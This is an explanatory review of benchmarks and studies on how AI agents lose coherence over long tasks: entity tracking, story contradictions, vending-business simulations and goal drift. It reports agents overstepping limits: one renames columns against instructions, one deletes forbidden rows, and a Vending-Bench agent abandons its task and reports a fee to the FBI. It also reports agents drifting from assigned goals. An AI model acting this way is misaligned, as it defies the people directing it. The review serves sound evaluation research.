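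LOCA-bench has 15 tasks, such as compiling a timetable of final exams from a course website and a set of emails. Each task comes in seven sizes. The instructions stay the same, but the simulated websites, inboxes and databases contain more, so the material an agent needs to read grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. There are five versions of each task at each size, or 525 tests in all. A script gives the agent a 1 if the final state of the files and databases matches the correct one, and a 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the percentage of tests passed by each of four of the seven models.

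| Model | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 200K |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 72.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 400K |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 1,050K |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 78.7 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 130K |

Some of the decline occurred because the program cut off the oldest text whenever a log outgrew the model's context window, but that can't explain all of it. At the 128K size, GPT-5.2's accuracy had already fallen by almost half, even though its logs averaged 141,000 tokens, far below its limit of 400,000. For most models, the amount they read also stopped growing once the material passed 96,000 tokens.

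Zeng and colleagues went through the logs and found four kinds of failure that were rare in short contexts. They give an example of each:

- An agent ignored the exam information in the emails.
- An agent changed the column names in a file after an instruction not to.
- An agent searched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that qualified, and stopped.
- An agent correctly read that a machine's vibration was 1.61, then recorded it as 2.46.

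They don't report how often each kind occurred. The score doesn't distinguish them either, since an agent gets a 0 for any of them.

A measure based on the log could do better on some of these failures. The two vibration values contradict each other, so a program that tracked the machine's properties could find the line where the number changed. The renamed columns are like the deleted rows in the customer table log, because in both cases the agent did something its instructions ruled out. The other two failures are omissions, so they would be as hard to find in the text as the missing check.

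The program around the model also affects the score, so a low score is not always evidence of a weakness in the model itself. When GPT-5.2 could write code that called the tools and returned only the final result, its accuracy at 128K rose from 38.7% to 49.3%. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 34.0% to 26.7% inside Anthropic's agent framework, partly because it launched helper agents without giving them the tools they needed.

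### Contradictions in long stories

ConStory-Bench (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Stories*) grades the text itself rather than its result. It has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some give only a minimal plot, while others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

The benchmark sorts errors into 19 types, in five groups: timeline, characters, setting, factual details and style. In one story, a character called Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6 and emerald eyes in paragraph 17. Most types are contradictions, but one is "abandoned plot elements", where a story introduces something important and never returns to it. This type resembles an unanswered question under discussion, and the missing check in the example log would fit well under it.

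An LLM judge, o4-mini, looks for the errors in four stages:

1. It scans the story for suspicious passages, with a separate prompt for each of the five groups.
2. It compares these passages in pairs and decides whether each pair is contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records quotations, their positions and an explanation.
4. It puts the results into a standard report.

The report therefore shows both where the story established a fact and where it contradicted that fact. No other test here does this automatically.

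To check the judge's accuracy, Li, Guo and colleagues had a language model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The judge flagged 622 errors, of which 550 were planted. Its precision was 0.884 (550/622), its recall was 0.55, and its F1 score was 0.678. If it is equally accurate on ordinary stories, they contain about 1.6 times as many errors as it flags.

Two professional web novelists found an average of only 138.5 planted errors, for an F1 score of 0.229. (The paper's text gives 0.281, but this doesn't match the precision and recall in its table.) The novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so their score doesn't show that the judge is better than a careful human reader. A paid editor with more time would presumably find far more errors.

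The main score is the consistency error density, which is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

density = errors ÷ (words ÷ 10,000)

The paper illustrates it with five imaginary stories.

| Story | Words | Errors | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

A model's score is the average of its stories' densities, which is 1.43 here. The paper's worked example instead divides all 6 errors by all 32,800 words, which gives 1.83. The two results differ because averaging gives the 800-word story as much weight as the 10,000-word one.

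GPT-5-Reasoning had the lowest error density, at 0.113, compared with 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.447 for MiniMax-M1-80k. Dividing errors by length changes some of these comparisons considerably. GPT-4o and GPT-5-Reasoning both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's density was much higher, at 0.711, because its stories were only about 1,200 words long and GPT-5-Reasoning's were about 9,000.

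The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. The correlation between the two was 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek V3.2. If every pair of statements in a story had the same chance of conflicting, doubling the number of statements would roughly quadruple the errors, because it roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Errors may have grown more slowly than this because most pairs are too unrelated to conflict, or because the judge misses more contradictions in longer stories.

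Some types of error span much longer distances than others. Contradictions about geography were on average 31% of the story's length away from the original fact, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. The average distance was only 4.7% for confusions of narrative perspective, such as a switch from "I" to "he".

A model's uncertainty as it writes may also help detect errors. In stories by two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning that the model spread its probability over more possible next words. A developer with access to these probabilities could check uncertain passages without any discourse analysis. But the study compares only averages, so it doesn't show how many errors this would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

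### Problems with error density

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 of the ConStory-Bench prompts and required stories of at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words. Each number in the table is an average error density.

| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
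| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors rose from about 0.5 per story to 0.8 as its stories grew from an average of 4,500 words to 12,100. Because length grew faster than errors, the model made fewer errors per word and so seems more consistent in longer stories. Li, Yang and colleagues note that a long story can dilute a small number of errors. Their sample is also small. GPT-5.4 nano's score of 0.08 represents about two errors in 20 stories, so one more would have raised it by about half.

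ConWriter is a program that makes a model write scene by scene. It keeps a record of events, the current state of each entity and unresolved plot threads, then repairs any scene that conflicts with the record. With Qwen3.5-Plus at 12,000 words, it halved the error density. But the stories also became about a third longer, so the number of errors fell by less, from about eight to about five.

The record seems to help. Removing it from the system raised the density for DeepSeek V4 Flash at 3,000 words from 0.13 to 0.75. This is a single experiment with 20 stories, but it suggests that tracking entities and open threads can prevent contradictions as well as detect them.

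Dilution would be a serious problem for agent logs. The example log has one contradiction in 56 words, so its density is about 179 errors per 10,000 words. If the agent had also written 5,544 words of accurate status updates, the density would fall to about 1.8, a hundred times lower, but the rows would still be missing. The number and seriousness of an agent's errors matter more than how much text surrounds them.

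### Running a business for months

Vending-Bench measures long-horizon coherence in dollars by having an agent run a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. Its score is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold products. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and most runs used about 25 million tokens.

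Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218. A person who played once, for five hours, ended with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

These failures usually began when the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived by the morning of the expected date, although it would not come until later that day. The agent tried to restock the machine, failed, and strayed from the task instead of waiting. In one run, Claude declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then answered further prompts by insisting that the business was dead.

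These last messages might score well on a discourse measure, because they stay on one subject and agree with one another. The agent's original mistake was about the state of an entity, an order that it treated as delivered while it was still in transit. Backlund and Petersson record the day each agent's sales stopped, which is when the failure showed in the results, but the false assumption came earlier.

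They also tested whether the agents failed because their memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. A larger memory did not help either. GPT-4o mini did worse with more of its history available than with less.

These models are now old. Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, and *AutoVend*, from October 2026, tests more recent models on a larger business. In *AutoVend*, one agent manages 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Customer demand follows a model based on sales records from 99 real machines. The table shows the average final value of each agent's cash and stock over three runs, alongside the result for a simple program that follows fixed rules for ordering and pricing.

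| Agent | Final value (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | not applicable (one run) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

All 15 runs by language models made a profit, so total collapse may have become less common, although the two simulations are too different for a direct comparison. The failures that *AutoVend* describes are smaller and more repetitive. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to make four deliveries of four units each when the warehouse had only three units of the product. It corrected the mistake, then made the same four impossible requests on day 168. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times. By the last order, the warehouse already held 2,158 units of one product that hadn't sold in the preceding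 month.

People could date these mistakes exactly only by inspecting the logs. The financial score also doesn't separate long-horizon coherence from business skill, so it is less specific than a direct score for goal drift. The rule-based program never forgets its rules, but GPT-6.1 Sol made far more money. A model with a poor result may have lost track of its plan or faithfully followed a bad one.

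The change in performance over time is also hard to interpret. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. This could be a sign of declining coherence, but the weather, holidays and stock levels had changed too.

### Variation between attempts

Kimi K3's standard deviation was 46% of its average, so a single run reveals little about what it will do next time. Hägele and colleagues separate this kind of variation from errors that a model makes consistently:

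error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how far individual attempts fall from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all the questions divided by the total error.

For coding tasks, they score an attempt 1 on each automated test its code passes and 0 on each it fails. Suppose an agent passes a test on three of four attempts. Its average score is 0.75, which is 0.25 short of a perfect 1, so bias² is 0.25², or 0.0625. The error is the average squared distance of the scores from 1, which is 0.25. Subtracting bias² from the error leaves a variance of 0.1875, so the error-incoherence is 0.1875/0.25, or 0.75. The table compares this agent with two worse ones.

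| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a single test that an agent can only pass or fail, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. The best agent in the table therefore has the highest error-incoherence, and the one that always fails scores zero. A high value describes the kind of errors an agent makes and doesn't mean that it makes many.

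The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this result. To test this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence even though their accuracy was about the same. But when they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign of trouble in an attempt rather than its cause.

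Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance, as theory predicts. Averaging is little help when an agent takes an action it can't undo, such as deleting a table, because it can't go back and make more attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Several critics dispute this:

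- RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the presentation blurs the technical meaning of "incoherence" with the ordinary one. A blog summary by Hägele and colleagues does call the measure simply "incoherence", while the paper now says "error-incoherence".
- A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion.
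- Another post there, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and different fixes.

One critic asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should be reassuring. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that measured trends should predict the behaviour of very advanced systems better than thought experiments.

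The objection about meaning matters most for long outputs, because error-incoherence doesn't show whether the text of any attempt makes sense. The measure also requires many attempts at the same task, which would be expensive when each one takes hours.

Models also score lower and less consistently when a user gives the instructions in pieces. For *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and three colleagues split complete instructions into parts and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models scored an average of 39% lower than when they received everything at once.

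The researchers then measured how well a model did on a good attempt, using the 90th percentile of its scores, and how unreliable it was, using the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Good attempts became only somewhat worse, but unreliability roughly doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, produced a complete answer too early and then relied on it even after the user had supplied the right information. Long agent tasks carry the same risk whenever a user adds a requirement partway through, such as a ban on deleting rows.

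### How the tests compare

Automatic methods can so far locate failures mainly in stories, and the judge that does this missed 45% of the planted errors. In long agent tasks, someone still has to read the log to find the failure. A discourse measure would be most useful for these tasks, if it could find the first wrong step more reliably than an LLM judge.

| Test | What it counts | Length | Does it show where the failure began? |
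|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA-bench | Tasks that end in the correct state | 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of material | No |
| ConStory-Bench | Errors per 10,000 words | Stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words requested | Yes, with quotations and positions |
| Vending-Bench | Value of cash and stock | Up to 2,000 messages | Only the day when sales stopped |
| AutoVend | Value of cash and stock, with separate scores for waste, pricing and other operations | 180 simulated days | Not without reading the log |
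| Error-incoherence | Share of error that comes from variation | Usually 30 or more attempts at one question or coding task | No |
| Instructions split over turns | Average score, good-attempt score and unreliability | One conversation of several turns, repeated | Not in the scores |

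## How do models lose track of entities?

An agent that treats an order as delivered too early, as in Vending-Bench, has the right entity but the wrong state for it. Avoiding such mistakes requires entity tracking. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) uses a recipe to distinguish this from coreference. A reader needs coreference to see that "a light batter" and "the final batter" are the same thing, and entity tracking to know that the eggs are now in the bowl, mixed with the flour.

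### The box task

Early evidence that language models could track entities was misleading. In 2021, Belinda Li and two colleagues trained a classifier to identify the contents of beakers from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The classifier was right for about 75% of the beakers. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of all the beakers were trivial cases, because their contents had not changed or they had ended up empty. The classifier was right for 86.8% of the trivial cases and 3.1% of the others.

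They designed a harder test. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, then lists up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains", and its answer counts only if it names every object in the box and nothing else. Here is a short version with three boxes:

| Statement | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
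| Starting contents | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated what each box contained at the start. Of the models in the main comparison, only a version of GPT-3.5 did clearly better than a random baseline. It was still right more than 25% of the time after seven changes to a box. GPT-3.5's training data included a lot of computer code, which may explain its better results. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later tested this explanation on other models.

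A model can get the right answer in two ways. It can update the whole table after every statement, so that the contents of any box are ready when the question comes, or it can wait for the question and then look back for the statements that matter to Box 1. A correct answer doesn't show which method the model used.

### Looking back instead of keeping a record

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models refer back to earlier text. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a model's activations, and applied them to CodeLlama-13B at the last word of the question, just before it answered.

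One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, they were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. A second set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question, and was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model represented the contents of the named box, but the probes could recover little about the others.

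The model seems to combine all the relevant statements at once, rather than going through the operations on that box one at a time. If it had gone through them one at a time, its earlier layers should have contained the box's earlier contents, and they did not. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

A failed linear probe is weak evidence by itself, because the model might encode the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. But Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They gave four Gemma and Llama models texts in which two boxes swap contents, and replaced parts of the models' activations to see which replacements changed the answer. The models kept the original pairings of boxes and objects and applied the swap only when the question asked about one of the boxes.

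### How removal goes wrong

Looking back through the text works well when an object is added, since the model only has to find the statement that mentions the object and the box together. Removal is harder because the model has to find an object and then leave it out. To process "Remove the jar from Box 2" correctly, the model should cancel the link between the jar and that box. Tang and colleagues found that models instead attach a "remove tag" to the word "jar", which makes them less likely to name a jar in their answer, whichever box the question is about.

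The activations at the box number also contain information about the removal, but erasing that information had no effect on the answer. Erasing the tag at the object's name, however, made the model name the object again.

In the original box task, this shortcut does no harm because each object appears in only one box. The researchers therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it should fail:

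- The text says to remove a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. The question is about Box 3.
- There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3.
- The text removes a peach from Box 1, puts it into Box 0 and asks about Box 0.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object and how many of these errors disappeared when the researchers erased the tag.

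| Situation | Errors, CodeLlama-13B | Errors, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object was never in that box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed, then put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The prediction held for the smaller model in all three situations, but the larger one almost never failed when an object came back, so its repair rate of 50% there is based on only a few errors. Erasing the tag also helped CodeLlama least in this situation, probably because the model has to work out which operation came last.

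Agents often delete a file and create another with the same name, or delete rows from one table but not another. In the log about the customer table, a model with this fault might see that the log table lost rows and conclude that the customer table did too. This is a guess about agents, since the experiment used short texts and required models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

### Stories about tidying a room

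Box descriptions read more like puzzles than ordinary prose. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses short stories instead. In one, Mia puts a pen into a small box and notices a coin in a drawer. She moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet into the small box. The task is to work out where the coin is.

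The stories have five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. Forty-eight people read stories from the first four levels, with up to 40 seconds to read each and 15 seconds to answer. They named the location themselves in half the trials and chose between options in the other half. To test models on the choice format, the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation with the object in the right place than to one with it in the wrong place.

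People chose correctly 79.3% of the time overall, and their accuracy fell from 89.0% at the easiest level to 76.0% at the hardest. When they had to name the location, it fell from 87.2% to 65.0%. The number of things to track explained the decline, while how recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

The smallest model, with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Models reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters, and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 89.6%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level, so sufficiently large models exceed human accuracy on this task. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "rint" changed their accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they were not relying on where people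 usually keep things.

However, the comparison is with people reading quickly. A model has access to every word of a story as it answers, and Kim and Schuster report that they themselves had no trouble with their own, harder task as long as they could reread the text.

The stories also require less of a model than the box task does. In every example that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is the last place that the story connects with the object, so a model can succeed by finding one statement, while a question about a box may require several. This probably explains much of the gap between the two tasks. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B's best accuracy after seven changes to a box was only 57.3%, even with worked examples in the prompt.

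### When an old value wins

Models have difficulty finding the latest value of something when a text has given it many values. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes*, using texts that repeatedly assign a new value to one variable among unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without reassignments. With reassignments, 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable.

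The model still had the current value. In a related test with conversations about people's preferences, when the model answered with an old preference, a linear probe could usually still read the current one, assigning it an average probability of 84.8%. The problem was in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text influences the next word. When the model was wrong, it gave old values a larger share of its attention.

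A simplified version of the mathematics shows why many updates cause trouble. Suppose the model copies one of the variable's values, and the current value has an attention score *s*₀ while the *k* old ones have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ. The probability of copying the current value is

P(current) = exp(*s*₀) / [exp(*s*₀) + exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₖ)]

Old values can together outweigh the current value, even when each has less weight than it does. If the current value gets three times the weight of each old one, the model copies it 75% of the time when there is one old value (3/4), 50% when there are three (3/6) and 25% when there are nine (3/12).

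Repeating an old value makes errors more likely. When a conversation repeated an earlier preference shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference 75.5% to 94.5% of the time. Stating that the repeated preference was out of date reduced this to 25.5%. Agents often summarise their progress, so a summary that repeats an outdated fact without marking it as old could cause similar errors.

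Guo and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by shifting attention from the old values to the current one. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%, but a cruder version of the method barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. The shift requires a program that already has the current value, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause of the errors than as a practical fix. For the Qwen and Mistral models, stating the current value before the question worked better.

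### Newer models and longer histories

Newer models handle simple updates much better than older ones. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested whether models could keep track of people in a line as they swapped places. GPT-3.5's accuracy was close to chance after two swaps, but GPT-4o's was still nearly perfect after ten. Guo and colleagues used texts that each contained 256 old values. GPT-4o gave an old value for 32 of the 36 texts, even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

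A task meant to challenge stronger models uses logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software release system. Each operation rotates the contents of two to four of 16 slots. The model has to ignore operations that someone aborted or ran only as a test, and then name the item in one slot without tools.

| Model | Correct from the full log | Correct from a list of the final contents |
|---|---|---|
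| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Opus reached its output limit without answering nine times, and in its other 13 errors it named an item that had been in the slot earlier. In one log, it traced an item's path backwards from the end and got 210 steps right before following the wrong slot. At that rate, the full path would have about 280 steps. Opus got 58% of its completed answers right. If errors were independent, that would require about 99.8% accuracy on each of 280 steps. A model that is rarely wrong on a single step can therefore still fail often on a long chain of changes.

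Most real updates don't form such long chains. In another test, four reasoning models had to choose suppliers or schedule meetings after constraints had changed, with up to 96 instructions in the history. They made the best choice in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. They never clearly chose the wrong option in the remaining cases, where answers were missing, cut off or in an invalid format.

These results are consistent with each other if models generally look up statements when they need an answer. Looking up one statement is easy, so even small models can follow a tidying story. Combining several statements is harder, and old values or a misplaced remove tag can interfere. The probe results also fit this explanation, because the successful probes read information about the box or preference that the question had named. None of the studies tested the whole explanation on one model.

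### Correct states and correct actions

Reasoning before each step lets a model write out intermediate states instead of working out everything at once. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) measured how much this helps an agent that has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a message reports that a file's lock status has changed, but not whether the file is now locked.

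When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned at each step. Notes from earlier steps were a poor substitute for reasoning because they went out of date. In 75 tests, a note correctly listed a file as unlocked, but a change described in a later message then locked it. An agent that did no further reasoning moved the file 31 times with the notes in its prompt and 10 times without them.

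Giving the model a correct record of the current state didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers put an accurate table of locks just before the command, Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts, compared with 6% when it had done its own reasoning. A log may therefore describe every file correctly and still contain a forbidden action, so the actions have to be checked as well.

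### Two scores for entities

A text can keep referring to the right entities while giving the wrong state for one of them. Reference continuity is the first of these properties, and state accuracy is whether the states that the text reports are correct. The log about the customer table says in U4 that the log table is large and in U6 that it is now small. Here are three ways it might continue:

| Possible next sentence | Reference continuity | State accuracy |
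|---|---|---|
| The log table is still small. | Good | Correct |
| The log table is still large. | Good | Wrong, an old value from U4 |
| The table is small, and the table is on server B. | Poor, because "the table" means two different things | Correct for both tables |

Centering and the entity grid give the first two sentences identical scores. DiscoTrack's question about whether two expressions refer to the same entity also tests only reference. A single score for "entity coherence" could rise as an agent's prose improved, even if its facts got worse.

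The beaker study also shows why a state accuracy score should separate entities that have changed from those that have not. Otherwise, almost any agent would look accurate on a long log full of unchanged files.

Errors about an entity's state also need to be sorted by type. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 234 scenarios, each a series of conversations in which facts and decisions change. It separately counts answers that give the current state, answers that give an outdated one, and other errors. With the full conversations in the prompt but no reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current state only 14.9% of the time. A system that used the same model but recorded which facts had replaced others gave it 36.3% of the time. The scenarios are designed to trap models, so these figures don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary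 use.

### From short tasks to long logs

The findings about how models track entities come from the shortest texts, and the longer tests measure only what the models answer or do.

| Task | Length | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Up to 12 operations | Answers and internal mechanism |
| Tidying stories | A few sentences | Answers |
| Locked files | 8 or 16 turns | Actions, answers and internal mechanism |
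| Changing facts across conversations | About 165 or 600 turns | Answers |
| Warehouse and software logs | 2,048 operations, or roughly 50,000 to 67,000 tokens | Answers |

The warehouse logs are the closest in length to long agent logs, and strong models can still lose track of an entity in them. But Guo and colleagues caution that constructed logs don't measure how often deployed agents fail. An agent that can run code could also avoid the problem by replaying the operations with a short program.

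Other features of real tasks could make tracking harder. In all the tasks in the table, the model can see the full history, whereas an agent on a long task may lose its earliest messages when the context window fills up. The text of the tasks in the table also includes every change that matters, so these tasks can't measure how often an agent assumes a change that isn't in any message, as the Vending-Bench agents did.

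## What causes goal drift, and is it a failure to track the discourse?

An agent can know the state of every entity in its task and still stop working towards the goal in its instructions. One explanation of goal drift is that a model loses track of its goal much as it loses track of the contents of a box. If so, a theory that follows entities and purposes through a text should help to detect drift. But there are at least two other explanations, and each predicts something different:

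- The agent loses sight of its goal. It should then have trouble stating the goal, and drift should grow as the instructions get further away.
- A pattern in the log outweighs the goal. Drift should then depend on what the earlier steps contain and not just on their length, and another agent's log should be able to cause it.
- The agent knows its goal but doesn't act on it. It should then state the goal correctly and do something else.

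More than one of these may be true. A strong pattern could be why an agent fails to act on a goal it knows.

### The stock-trading experiment

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage the investments of a fictional fund. The system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, gives the agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter, the agent receives a budget, some news and a list of stocks, and uses tools to look up emissions and trade stocks. The fastest-growing stocks belong to companies with high emissions, so the agent has to choose between profit and the environment.

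The experiment pushes the agent off its goal in two ways. One is pressure from news articles and emails, such as a pension fund's complaint that environmental rules are costing retirees money. These messages never tell the agent to change its goal. The other is goal switching, where the instructions tell the agent to maximize profit until the fund reaches $5 billion and then immediately start minimizing emissions. The agent has to check the fund's size and notice for itself when to switch.

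Drift through action is the share of available money that an agent puts into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share it puts there in the run being scored. If these are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction applies only after a switch. It measures how much more of the final portfolio is still in the old stocks than in an undisturbed run. Both scores use only the agent's trades, not what it writes about them.

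When the system prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit had action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 quarters of pressure, and those told to minimize emissions had scores of 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal greatly reduced drift.

Goal switching caused drift even with this stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, or about 15,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction in logs of more than 100,000 tokens. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Agents often bought the right new stocks but kept old ones they should have sold.

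### What in the log produces drift

Arike and colleagues changed the log in several ways to find the cause of goal drift. To test the effect of distance from the instructions alone, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Almost every model drifted much less, so distance explains little of the drift.

They also emptied the log at the switch but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. The agent still had the same holdings to manage, so a complicated portfolio doesn't explain the growth either. This counts against one simple entity-tracking account, although the agent could look up its holdings with a tool instead of remembering them.

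One test of pattern-matching kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Agents drifted more when the log contained more of these strings. An agent that merely continued them couldn't call its tools, so it would get the maximum drift score.

Drift in this test correlated with drift in the original experiment at 0.70 to 0.89 in five of six comparisons and at 0.16 in the other. But each correlation uses only five phase lengths. Both kinds of drift also tend to rise with length, so they would correlate somewhat even if they had different causes. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

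Finally, they swapped logs between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Claude drifted through action for the first time when it continued one by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the models remained.

### Drift from a weaker model's log

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and investigated this last effect further. Their drift score uses the current portfolio:

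drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) ÷ total

Suppose an agent has 100 to invest and puts 70 into stocks that fit its goal and 30 into stocks that don't. Its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 30)/100, or 0.3. If it left the 30 uninvested, the score would be 0.15. An agent that corrects its portfolio can bring this score back to zero, whereas the action score in the earlier experiment was cumulative.

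GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, while all the newer models showed little or no drift. But when newer models took over for the next ten quarters from a log in which GPT-4o mini had been drifting, several continued its drift. The table shows five of them. "Thinking" marks a version that reasons before it answers.

| Model | After taking over a drifting log | After a change of system prompt | When a user contradicts the system prompt |
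|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal | Always obeys the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal | Always obeys the system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually names the goal but pursues it poorly | Usually adopts the new goal | Obeys the system prompt more often than the version without reasoning |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Adopts the new goal | Mostly obeys the user |
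| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Third best at obeying the system prompt |

These results support the pattern explanation more directly than the results with random strings do. The newer models had kept to the same goal under the same kind of pressure, and the main difference was another agent's behaviour in the log.

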